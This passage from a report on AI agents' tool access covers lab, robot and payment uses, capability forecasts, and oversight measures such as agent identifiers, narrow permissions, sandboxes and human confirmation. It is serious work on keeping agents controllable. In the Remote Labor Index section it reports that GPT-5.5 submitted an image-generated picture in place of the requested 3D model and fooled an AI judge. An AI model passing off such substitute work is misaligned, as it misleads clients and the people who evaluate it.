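In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory and given it the goal of making a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply. The process was cell-free, meaning it used protein-making machinery taken out of living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, a program rejected any that the machines couldn't carry out, and the laboratory tested the rest. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch.

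Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes. The best one cut the cost of the protein by 40% from the previous best result. People prepared and loaded the ingredients and oversaw improvements to the procedures.

This experiment is good evidence that access to equipment lets a model do something it otherwise couldn't, because without the laboratory GPT-5 could only have suggested recipes. It is weaker evidence of how much the model itself contributed, because an ordinary optimisation program can also choose new recipes from old results and might have found much of the same saving with 36,000 tests. The experiment also covered only one protein in one system.

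An earlier system, Coscientist, shows how much the physical connections between instruments matter. Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described it in *Nature* in 2023. It used GPT-4 to plan two common types of reaction and write the commands for a liquid-handling robot. When one command failed, it looked up the correct one in the robot's documentation and fixed its code. But it couldn't move the plates between instruments, so a person carried them.

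Drug companies routinely use automated laboratory equipment, mostly controlled by conventional software. Experiments directed by a language model are still individual research projects.

### Robots and drones

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, motors and control programs. The ROS MCP server lets an agent read and send those messages. Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that it can direct anything from robot dogs to industrial machines without changes to the robot's code. They also mention Stack-chan, a small desk robot that is itself an MCP server.

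A connector for a robot that already uses ROS therefore takes little work to build, but controlling the robot well is harder. If an agent tells a robot to roll forward at 0.2 metres a second and then spends five seconds interpreting a camera image, the robot travels a metre in the meantime, and its own controller has to stop it from hitting anything. A faster model would shorten the delay, but most designs will probably leave emergency braking to simpler software.

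These examples come from an anniversary post celebrating inventive uses of MCP. The post gives no figures for how often anyone uses them. Stein's collection also includes servers for drone navigation, but no record of flights. It is safest to treat all of them as demonstrations. Warehouses use large numbers of robots every day, but specialised software controls most of them, so counting them as AI agents would make physical action by agents look far more common than it is.

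### Phone calls and hired people

An agent can also act in the physical world by asking a person to do something. Phone calls are an established way to do this. Since 2025, Google has let people in the United States have its AI call local businesses to ask about prices and availability, and many companies use voice agents to answer customers. Such calls are routine, but most serve a narrow purpose that the company chose in advance. A general tool that lets any agent call any number has no such limit. American rules on robocalls also cover AI-generated voices, so many calls need the recipient's consent first.

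RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, offers an MCP server that lets agents find people and pay them to run errands. An agent could in principle use it to get almost any physical task done, including carrying plates across a laboratory, but a *Wired* reporter who signed up found that the work on offer was mostly promotion for AI start-ups. People had probably planned much of that work, even if an agent posted the request.

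| Action | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small x402 payments | In regular use, but mostly not by identifiable agents |
| Card payments by an agent | Live in some countries, pilots in others, very small share |
| Model-directed laboratory work | Individual research projects |
| Robots and drones through MCP | Demonstrations, no usage figures |
| Phone calls | Routine for narrow purposes |
| Hiring people for errands | Open to agents, little evidence of real demand |

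### Why physical action grows more slowly

A developer can copy a payment server to a thousand computers in minutes, but a thousand robot arms need money, floor space and maintenance. Equipment also limits how much a better model can help. If a laboratory's machines can process 20 plates a day and the model can already plan 200, planning twice as fast won't increase the number of plates processed, though a better model can still help by choosing better experiments.

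Safety approval also takes time. The company that installs an industrial robot usually has to assess the risks of the whole setup, including the robot's tool, its surroundings and the job. A robot that moves cardboard boxes safely needs a new assessment before it handles knives. Assessing each job this way is difficult when an agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, because nobody can list every command in advance. The practical answer is to set limits on the robot's speed, force and working area that no command can override, but those limits also reduce what the agent can do.

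A mandate can cap the loss from a bad purchase at $200, but no such cap exists when a robot arm strikes a worker. The injured person might have a claim against the factory, the robot's maker, the installer or the agent's developer. Until courts or contracts settle who pays, insurers have reason to be cautious.

Physical mistakes can also prevent an agent from trying again. Suppose an agent gets a step right 90% of the time and always notices a failure. If it can undo the failure and retry once, its success rate rises to 99%, and it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps. If a failure breaks the only sample, the success rate stays at 90% per step, and the chance of completing ten steps falls to about 35%. Developers can let an agent practise in a simulator without breaking real samples, but this only helps if the simulator closely matches the real equipment.

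## Forecasts that leave out or include the supply of tools

Forecasting how much work agents will do next year requires predicting both how capable the models will be and which systems they will be able to reach. Two of the best-known forecasting methods extrapolate only capability, based on models' release dates, and have no separate term for the supply of tools.

### From release dates to benchmark scores

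Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published one of these methods in February 2025. It has two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of the best models available at each date. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score on a particular benchmark:

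```
rating          = a × release date + b
benchmark score = σ(c × rating + d)
σ(x)            = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The constants a, b, c and d come from past data. The curve keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. If c × rating + d rises from 0 to 1, 2 and then 3, the predicted score rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal improvements in the rating therefore add less and less to the score as it approaches 100%.

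The researchers compared this method with five others by fitting each one to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. This method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. One of the others did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but it needed each model's scores on several benchmarks, which weren't always available for the newest models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy over several years.

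To forecast agents' performance, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Every model had the same three tools: a Bash shell (a command line), a Python shell and a file editor. Each run could last at most 50 messages.

Keeping the tools fixed makes it easier to see what the models contribute. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in this simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The better harnesses typically let the model do more, gave it more computing time or included instructions written for the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one for their own harness and one that also used the best publicly reported results:

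| Benchmark | Simple harness, January 2026 | Best harnesses, January 2026 | 90% with simple harness | 90% with best harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The choice of harness changes the predicted date of a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified by 22 months. Both harnesses give the agent a command line and all the code it needs, so the difference does not come from access to new systems.

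The forecast for the best harnesses has held up well so far. Extending it backwards gives a score of 75% to 80% for August 2025, and a forum post by tdko put the best score at about 75% when GPT-5 came out that month. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By June 2026 the top score was 95%, according to the software agency Digital Applied (2026).

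These scores can't test the forecast for the simple harness, because each developer uses its own harness for the leaderboard. The method predicted the leaders' progress without a term for tools, but it didn't hold tools constant, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time, including harnesses. If harnesses had stopped improving, the forecast would probably have been too high, and the formula wouldn't have shown why.

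### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts that an agent using the model will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works.

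METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR runs each agent six times on every task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve like this one:

```
chance of success = σ(a − b × log(human time))
```

The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the time at which it crosses 80%, which is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data:

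| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled between the last two rows, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), but a company that wants to hand over work without checking it should probably pay more attention to the last column.

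*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. The update added much longer tasks because the old set gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a horizon of 40 hours would become about 400 hours by November 2027.

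Forecasts based on this trend have recently been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A horizon of one working week in November would be at about the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

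The growth rate of time horizons is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

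Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This affects comparisons between current and earlier progress more than it affects the current trend, since the best models are now far above 30 minutes.

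METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex. Its trend can therefore include some progress in harnesses, as can the forecast for SWE-bench's best harnesses. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks, and most of the 14 models it remeasured stayed within their earlier margins of error. This is mild evidence that the details of the testing software don't determine the results.

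But METR's tasks are self-contained, and the human experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the A × C formula, access is therefore 100% by design, and the horizon describes competence. Even an agent with a 400-hour horizon couldn't read the valve factory's delivery records without access to the warehouse program.

Competence also rises unevenly across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone forecasting office work shouldn't assume that competence at tasks requiring judgment will double as quickly as the horizon for software.

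### Tools measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 and expressed the benefit of a tool in the units people use for models. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) to match the improvement from the tool:

```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
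```

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that gets the same score without the tool. A gain of 5 means the tool helps as much on that benchmark as five times the training compute would.

Their clearest example is Toolformer, a small language model that Schick and colleagues trained to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations, while GPT-3's took an estimated 3.1 × 10²³, about 21 times as many. Toolformer outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the original training compute.

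The gain was much smaller on other tasks. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, so the gain was at least sevenfold. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though it could use a translation tool.

Davidson and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one of these numbers. They ran no experiments of their own, and Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families, so part of the gap may not come from tools. Researchers who introduce a technique also tend to choose benchmarks that suit it. And a gain can be large because extra training barely helps on a benchmark, rather than because the tool helps a lot.

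The gains from several techniques probably can't be multiplied together. Two tools that each give a 20-fold gain on mathematics are unlikely to give a 400-fold gain together, because they may help with the same questions.

The compute-equivalent gain can't be measured when a model can't do the task at all without a tool. No amount of training lets a model without tools move a meeting in Google Calendar, so C′ doesn't exist. The measure therefore can't show what connectors to private systems add, which is what a forecaster would most like to know about tools. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead of an agent and a bare model.

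Newer results give a rough idea of how much tools help on tasks that models can attempt with or without them. In the Humanity's Last Exam scores from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools slightly outscored the stronger Claude Fable 5 without them, and GPT-5.5 with tools beat Opus 4.8 without them. Tools raised scores about as much as moving up to the next-best of the three models, which is a useful gain, but the exam covers only one kind of question.

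### A forecast with both competence and access

Suppose an agent is competent at 40% of an office's tasks and has the access it needs for 25% of them. If the two are independent, it completes 10% of the tasks. Over the next two years, competence rises to 80% and access to 50%, so the agent completes 40%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the model's progress but assumed access would stay at 25% would have expected 20%.

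These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on what happens to access:

| Access over the two years | Final access | Completed share at 80% competence |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as owners open more systems | 50% | 40% |
| Stalls | 25% | 20% |
| Falls after new restrictions | 15% | 12% |
| Rises in proportion to competence | 50% | 40% |

The model-only forecast is right if access stays the same. If the model becomes twice as good but restrictions cut access to 15%, the office gets only a fifth more finished work. Someone looking only at the office's results might wrongly conclude that AI progress had slowed.

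The first and last rows give the same answer for different reasons. In the last row, better models write the missing connectors or work through the screen, so access is 0.625 times competence (C). The completed share is then 0.625 × C², which a forecaster could predict from the model's competence alone. The two rows would give different answers if the model were less competent than expected. At 60% competence, the agent would complete 30% of tasks if access still reached 50%, but only 22.5% if access fell in proportion to competence.

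A forecaster could also go wrong by extrapolating the completed share itself. It rose fourfold, from 10% to 40%, but another fourfold rise is impossible because, even without new restrictions, access can only double again and competence can rise by only a quarter.

Researchers have measured some of these quantities much better than others:

- **Competence with fixed tools** has good measurements on test tasks, such as the rescored MCP-Atlas results. Office work is messier, so the level there is less certain.
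- **The starting level of access and its change** are both guesses, because neither counts of public tools nor records of restrictions show what share of an office's tasks an agent can reach.
- **The effect of competence on access** is a guess as well, because it is unclear how many AI-written connectors would have existed anyway.
- **The overlap between the two** is unknown. If agents are competent at only half of the newly opened tasks but 80% of the old ones, the first row of the table gives 32.5% instead of 40%.

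Uncertainty about access can easily matter more than uncertainty about models. The forecast rises from 12% to 40% as final access goes from 15% to 50%, but only from 30% to 45% as competence goes from 60% to 90% with access at 50%. These ranges are invented too, but a company could replace the ones for access with its own data by checking, for each of 200 recent jobs, whether its agent could lawfully reach every system involved.

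### What explains the rise in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a good test of how hard it is to separate the effects of models from those of tools. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects, such as product designs, animations, floor plans and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and people judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

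The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on 9 November 2026, equivalent to about 99 projects. Comparing these two figures alone would credit the model with the effects of everything else that changed in between, including the tools.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up, in place by July 2026, in which agents work on a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, including Blender and the sound editor Audacity. They can use both the screen and a command line, and they have up to 24 hours and a powerful graphics chip if the project needs one. A second agent acts as a demanding client and sends the work back until it is satisfied or the budget runs out.

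| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the centre probably updated the figure after finishing the remaining 22 projects.

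The two Claude models in the July results make the best comparison. Both ran in Claude Code with the same programs, so the tools can't explain why Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8. The budget may explain some of the difference. Fable 5 had $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, partly because Fable 5's tokens cost more. In Anthropic's November table, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%. If their test conditions were similar to Fable 5.2's, the choice of model accounts for a difference of about 20 points.

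There is less evidence about the tools' contribution. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 with a command line and with a computer-use harness. It completed 1.7% of projects with the command line and 0.8% with computer use, a difference of only two projects. They concluded that models couldn't yet take full advantage of a computer's screen. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was adding computer use to every agent it tested. This fits the idea that some tools become useful only once the model is good enough, in which case part of the gain comes from the model and the tools together.

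Better models therefore probably explain most of the rise, with an unknown contribution from the desktop, the second agent and the larger budgets. Specialised connectors probably explain very little, because each project comes with its files and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that required talking to the client or joining a team, so an agent rarely needs access to anyone else's systems. To separate the effect of the models from that of the set-up, researchers could run an October 2025 model in the July 2026 set-up and Fable 5 in the old one.

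The index's results also limit how far forecasters can apply METR's trend. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. Agents can fail to transcribe music that a professional transcribes quickly, yet they finish hours of coding in minutes. A forecaster therefore can't convert a longer time horizon directly into a higher automation rate.

Using an AI agent as a cheaper judge would also give the wrong forecast. When the centre replaced its human judges with one, GPT-5.5's rate was 17.9% instead of 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator rather than from the 3D model the client wanted. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, which the AI judge couldn't do reliably.

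### Forecasts of ability and adoption

Some forecasts separate what a machine can do from how much people will use it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. But robots are cheap enough to compete with workers on only 0.3% of job tasks. If their prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

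A forecast based only on ability would miss nearly all of that delay. The same method works for software agents, but the 40-year figure doesn't apply to them, because a company doesn't have to buy a new machine for every connector it turns on. A forecaster could separately estimate the share of office tasks that agents can do, the share they have access to and the share for which they are cheap enough, as long as the shares don't count the same obstacle twice. Anthropic's projection changes only the price of robots, so even it leaves out the effects of regulation and people's preferences, which it lists as further barriers to adoption.

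Tests on a company's own work could supply better numbers for office agents. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, which require an agent to gather context and use tools. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

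Hong and colleagues also ask why AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They say that benchmarks often compare models with older models instead of people, favour tasks that are easy to grade and sometimes influence how developers train their models. These are all problems with measuring competence, so a forecaster who blamed the whole gap on missing access would make the opposite mistake to one who considered only the model.

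### The case for tracking only models

A model-only forecaster can reply that the tests already include tools. Pimpale and colleagues supplied two shells, METR supplies a harness for each model, and the Remote Labor Index now supplies a desktop. With a shell and a browser, a good enough model can do most things that software allows. On this view, whether a factory lets an agent into its warehouse program affects AI's economic impact but not its capabilities.

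This is a strong argument when whoever runs the agent also owns the systems it needs. An AI company that wants agents to do its research can give them its code, data and computers. Access is then close to 100%, and the completed share nearly equals competence. For this reason, METR's focus on abilities relevant to AI research makes sense. Someone forecasting how soon AI will speed up AI research can ignore the supply of connectors with little loss of accuracy.

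The argument is weaker as a description of past trends, because the tools in the tests changed. The Remote Labor Index gained a desktop and a second agent between its first results and July 2026, and the best SWE-bench scores come from harnesses that developers kept improving. Measuring the trend for models alone requires results from tests with fixed tools, such as the rescored MCP-Atlas results.

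It also doesn't help someone who has to forecast economic impact, such as jobs, sales or productivity, because an agent with a browser still can't use a system if the owner refuses it a login. A manager at the valve factory could use METR's trend to judge when an agent will be able to match invoices with orders and deliveries. To predict when the agent will actually pay those invoices, the manager would also have to find out when the factory plans to replace its 20-year-old warehouse program.

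## Oversight of agents through the tools they use

An agent with access to pay real invoices can also pay fraudulent ones. Some researchers and officials therefore want to control agents where they connect to outside systems, in addition to regulating models and computing power. This approach is most promising where a bank or another regulated company has to approve each action, and least promising where an agent runs its own code on its owner's computer.

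Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a detailed version of the proposal in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They use "agent infrastructure" to mean shared systems and protocols outside the agent that affect how it deals with others, as distinct from changes to the AI system itself, such as training it to follow instructions. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which apply to all drivers regardless of their training. It includes ways to identify agents, intervene while they work and undo what they have done.

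### Models, computing power and outside services

Five questions help compare the places where a government or company could exercise control. Outside services are split into two columns because the answers for a bank and an ordinary website are very different.

| Question | Models | Computing power | Payments and regulated services | Open web and local code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can activity be seen? | Yes, on the developer's servers | Data centres yes, the work inside them less so | Yes, the provider records each transaction | Rarely |
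| Can access be refused? | Yes, until the weights are public | Yes, for new chips and rented servers | Yes | Only by websites that recognise the agent |
| Are there few gatekeepers? | At the frontier | Yes, very few chip makers | Few card networks, but thousands of banks | No |
| Are substitutes scarce? | Less so as open models improve | For training, but less so for use | Mostly, apart from cryptocurrency | No |
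| Does control survive public weights? | No | Partly | Yes | Barely |

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that computing power is well suited to regulation because governments can detect large data centres, count chips and deal with only a few suppliers. Regulating it is most useful while a developer is training a frontier model, because running a finished model takes much less hardware, which many more people can afford.

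Rules based on training compute can also fail to account for the capabilities that tools add. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose a model's training took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and a tool improves its performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The model then performs that task as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, but its own training compute is still below the threshold.

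Such improvements can be very cheap, as they were for Toolformer, and a government couldn't realistically license everyone able to make them. Controls on outside services partly solve this problem, because someone who improves an agent still needs a bank to accept its payments. They don't help when an improvement, such as a better method of writing code, needs no outside service.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw the model or see how people use it. A bank can still apply the same checks to a payment, whichever model requested it. This is the best argument for controlling payments, but it is based on how payments work rather than on results, because agents make too few payments for anyone to compare yet the harm agents do with and without a particular control.

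TechNet (2026), an American technology industry association, wants layered defences across the model, its tools and its environment. Technology companies have an interest in avoiding strict rules on any one layer, but TechNet is right that no single control guarantees security.

### Watching what developers publish

Regulators can monitor which tools developers publish before many agents use them. As part of a continuing collaboration with the Bank of England, the UK's AI Security Institute tried this with the country's financial authorities, searching Stein's collection of public MCP servers for tools that make payments. This monitoring gives officials information but no power to remove a tool.

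A cryptocurrency wallet from the exchange Coinbase shows how early the warning can come. Stein reports that an MCP tool for a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official one in April. Coinbase's website announced a wallet for agents in the middle of the year, and surveys of regulated companies hadn't yet recorded such wallets. One example can't show how often this method would give months of warning or alert officials to tools that nobody ends up using.

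Stein also sorted payment servers by how much they can do without outside approval. Some only read invoices or payment histories, and some create a payment request for a person to complete. Others make payments, either through a company such as Stripe or directly, as with a blockchain transfer. The route matters for control because Stripe can refuse a payment, while a direct transfer may not involve any company that could.

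Download locations can help a regulator decide what to investigate. For example, most recorded downloads of one financial trading server came from Cyprus, so British officials might reasonably give it less attention. But the locations come from internet addresses and cover only some downloads.

Monitoring GitHub misses the private tools that agents can write. Stein recommends public monitoring mainly for early scanning, followed by interviews, surveys and usage records. For finance, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity clusters in certain markets or at certain times, and how closely their actions are correlated. A central bank would need these figures to notice many agents withdrawing money at once. Banks and payment companies would have to supply them, and would first need a way to tell an agent's payment from a person's.

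### Identifiers for agents

Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each agent instance, meaning a model with its own tools and history that works for a particular user. Identifying the model isn't enough, because two people can run the same model for very different purposes. A further process, identity binding, checks who a person or company is and links that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.

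Existing credentials can trace some of an agent's actions. If the valve factory's agent signs in to the accounting system with its own access token, the system's log can show which agent made a payment. But the token is specific to that system, so it can't connect the payment to what the agent did elsewhere. It also can't link the agent to any helper agents it creates. A shared identifier could do both if other companies recognised it.

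The identifier doesn't have to make anyone's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when the law required, as internet providers can identify customers in criminal investigations. However, a leak could reveal which services someone's agent uses, and the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding won't suit every use, and it is much easier to justify for a bank transfer than for reading a newspaper.

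Most official work so far covers the easier case of a company identifying its own agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops voluntary guidelines for agents through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project that would use existing standards, including MCP and OAuth, to identify agents, limit their permissions and log their actions. The project would at first leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't yet help a shop such as Amazon decide which shopping agents to let in.

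Agents that work for consumers are harder to identify. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, explains that a business may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially if the user has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but this work is early. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops sign-in standards, told NIST that the identity and access systems agents rely on are still maturing. The US government also lacks a unified system for identifying agents across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST continued its project in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but a shared identifier that works across companies still seems some way off.

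Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents, which a service could close in an emergency without cutting off human users. When they wrote, agents had trouble with pages designed for people, so they would have had reason to use a simpler channel. Chan and colleagues warned that this advantage might not last, and agents can now operate most ordinary software through the screen. Services will therefore probably need to offer agents another incentive to use a separate channel, such as higher request limits.

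### Permissions for a single task

The valve factory could give its agent a permanent key to the accounting system, but anyone who obtained the key could use it, and the system couldn't identify the caller. The factory could instead issue a token that allows one payment of up to $12,000 to one supplier and expires after ten minutes. Even a key that expired after a year would be open to misuse for over 50,000 times as long.

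In *Back to the Future*, NIST says that standards already exist for short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and that there is also a method that helps stop thieves from using stolen tokens. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidance on protecting tokens. The service's owner has to support narrow permissions, and the customer's administrator has to use them. Many companies instead use broad, long-lived credentials because these are often the fastest way to get an agent working.

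Narrow permissions are also hard to write in advance because an agent chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how a company that can't fully predict those steps can keep the agent's permissions to a minimum. If the factory's agent discovers halfway through that it needs the delivery record, it must stop and ask for access, unless it already has more access than it usually needs. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. A clerk might be allowed to see each record separately but not a summary that reveals how much the factory pays every supplier.

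General-purpose tools make it harder to say what a permission allows. Permission to send cryptocurrency is fairly clear, but permission to use a browser could cover reading the news, downloading malware or emptying a bank account. Stein warns that reviewing each potentially risky use of such tools would be a lot of work for people.

The most practical answer is to limit what the agent can reach and change, whichever tool it uses. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* includes a way to sort tools by whether they can only read or also make changes, and by whether they work in a trusted environment. This separates a search agent that only reads the open web from a coding agent that can edit a company's own files. The factory could let its agent browse supplier websites freely but require a separate, narrow permission for each payment. Stein also suggests monitoring published skills, because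 the instructions for a browser task show its purpose more clearly than the browser tool does.

This answer doesn't work well for local code. An agent that runs under its owner's account can usually do whatever the owner can, and the computer's records may not show which of them acted. NIST recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can run commands without reaching everything else on the computer. A sandbox helps a careful owner prevent mistakes, but an owner who wants the agent to cause harm can run it without one.

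### When a person has to confirm

Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions, such as large transfers or legal registrations. The harness could ask for this confirmation, but a bank or public registry could enforce it better, because the agent's owner can't remove a check that runs on someone else's system.

Asking for approval too often can make the check useless, because people get used to clicking "allow" just to keep the agent working. NIST calls this consent fatigue. Suppose the factory's agent requests 300 approvals a day and the clerk spends ten seconds on each. The clerk spends 50 minutes on approvals but has little time to compare each invoice with its order. If the agent asks only about the six largest payments, the clerk can spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

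Someone then has to decide which actions are consequential. A fixed rule based on the payment amount is easy to understand but would miss a small payment to a fraudulent supplier. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight layer that monitors the agent, detects when it needs outside intervention, and lets a person or a trusted automated system step in. Some harnesses already include simple versions of this layer. However, AI companies may offer less control than users want if a limit on purchases or advertising would reduce their income.

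Another option is to make actions reversible. If the accounting system holds each payment for an hour, the factory can cancel mistakes without having to approve every payment beforehand. But if reversals are too easy, users may supervise their agents less carefully and leave banks or sellers to bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest using insurance with a deductible, so the user still pays part of the loss. Reversal also can't undo a physical injury.

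### Customer checks by banks and laboratories

Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and they can freeze accounts or refuse suspicious payments. A government can therefore extend existing duties to agents instead of creating a new regulator. The main gap is that a bank may know who owns an account but not whether a person or an agent requested a payment. Cryptocurrency is harder to control. Exchanges may check their customers, but people can also make transfers with software on their own computers.

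A remote laboratory can likewise refuse to run an experiment, whichever model designed it. It could check who the customer is, whether the work has a legitimate purpose and whether the requested materials or steps need a specialist's review. Staff who load the ingredients give the laboratory another chance to stop the work.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA offer a precedent, since members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have long screened customers and orders under a voluntary code. Remote laboratories don't have a common standard that is as well established, so a customer refused by one could try another. Checks will therefore work best if most laboratories apply similar rules and can warn one another about suspicious requests.

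### Registry checks and their cost

Registries and directories can check tools before people install them. The official MCP Registry verifies that a publisher controls the account or web domain used in a server's name, which makes it harder to impersonate a company. This check doesn't show that the server is safe, or even that its code still exists.

Other companies could learn more from a certificate, such as which tools an agent can use or how much it may do without approval. The certificate's value would depend on who issues it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped checks it claimed to make. They also cite evidence that the certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A poor certificate for agents could likewise give companies false confidence.

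Mandatory checks could also protect large companies from competition. If a review costs $20,000 a year, that is two cents per user for a connector with a million users, but $2,000 per user for a small accounting program's connector with ten. A volunteer who maintains the smaller connector would probably stop offering it.

Regulators could reduce the advantage that reviews give large companies by matching each review to the harm a tool could do. A tool that reads weather forecasts might need only a free automated scan, while one that moves money would need a full review. An organisation that doesn't sell agents should make the review decisions, and large companies' own agents should have to pass the same checks. Large companies would still have some advantage, because even a fair review costs a small developer more per user.

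### Risks of a shared protocol

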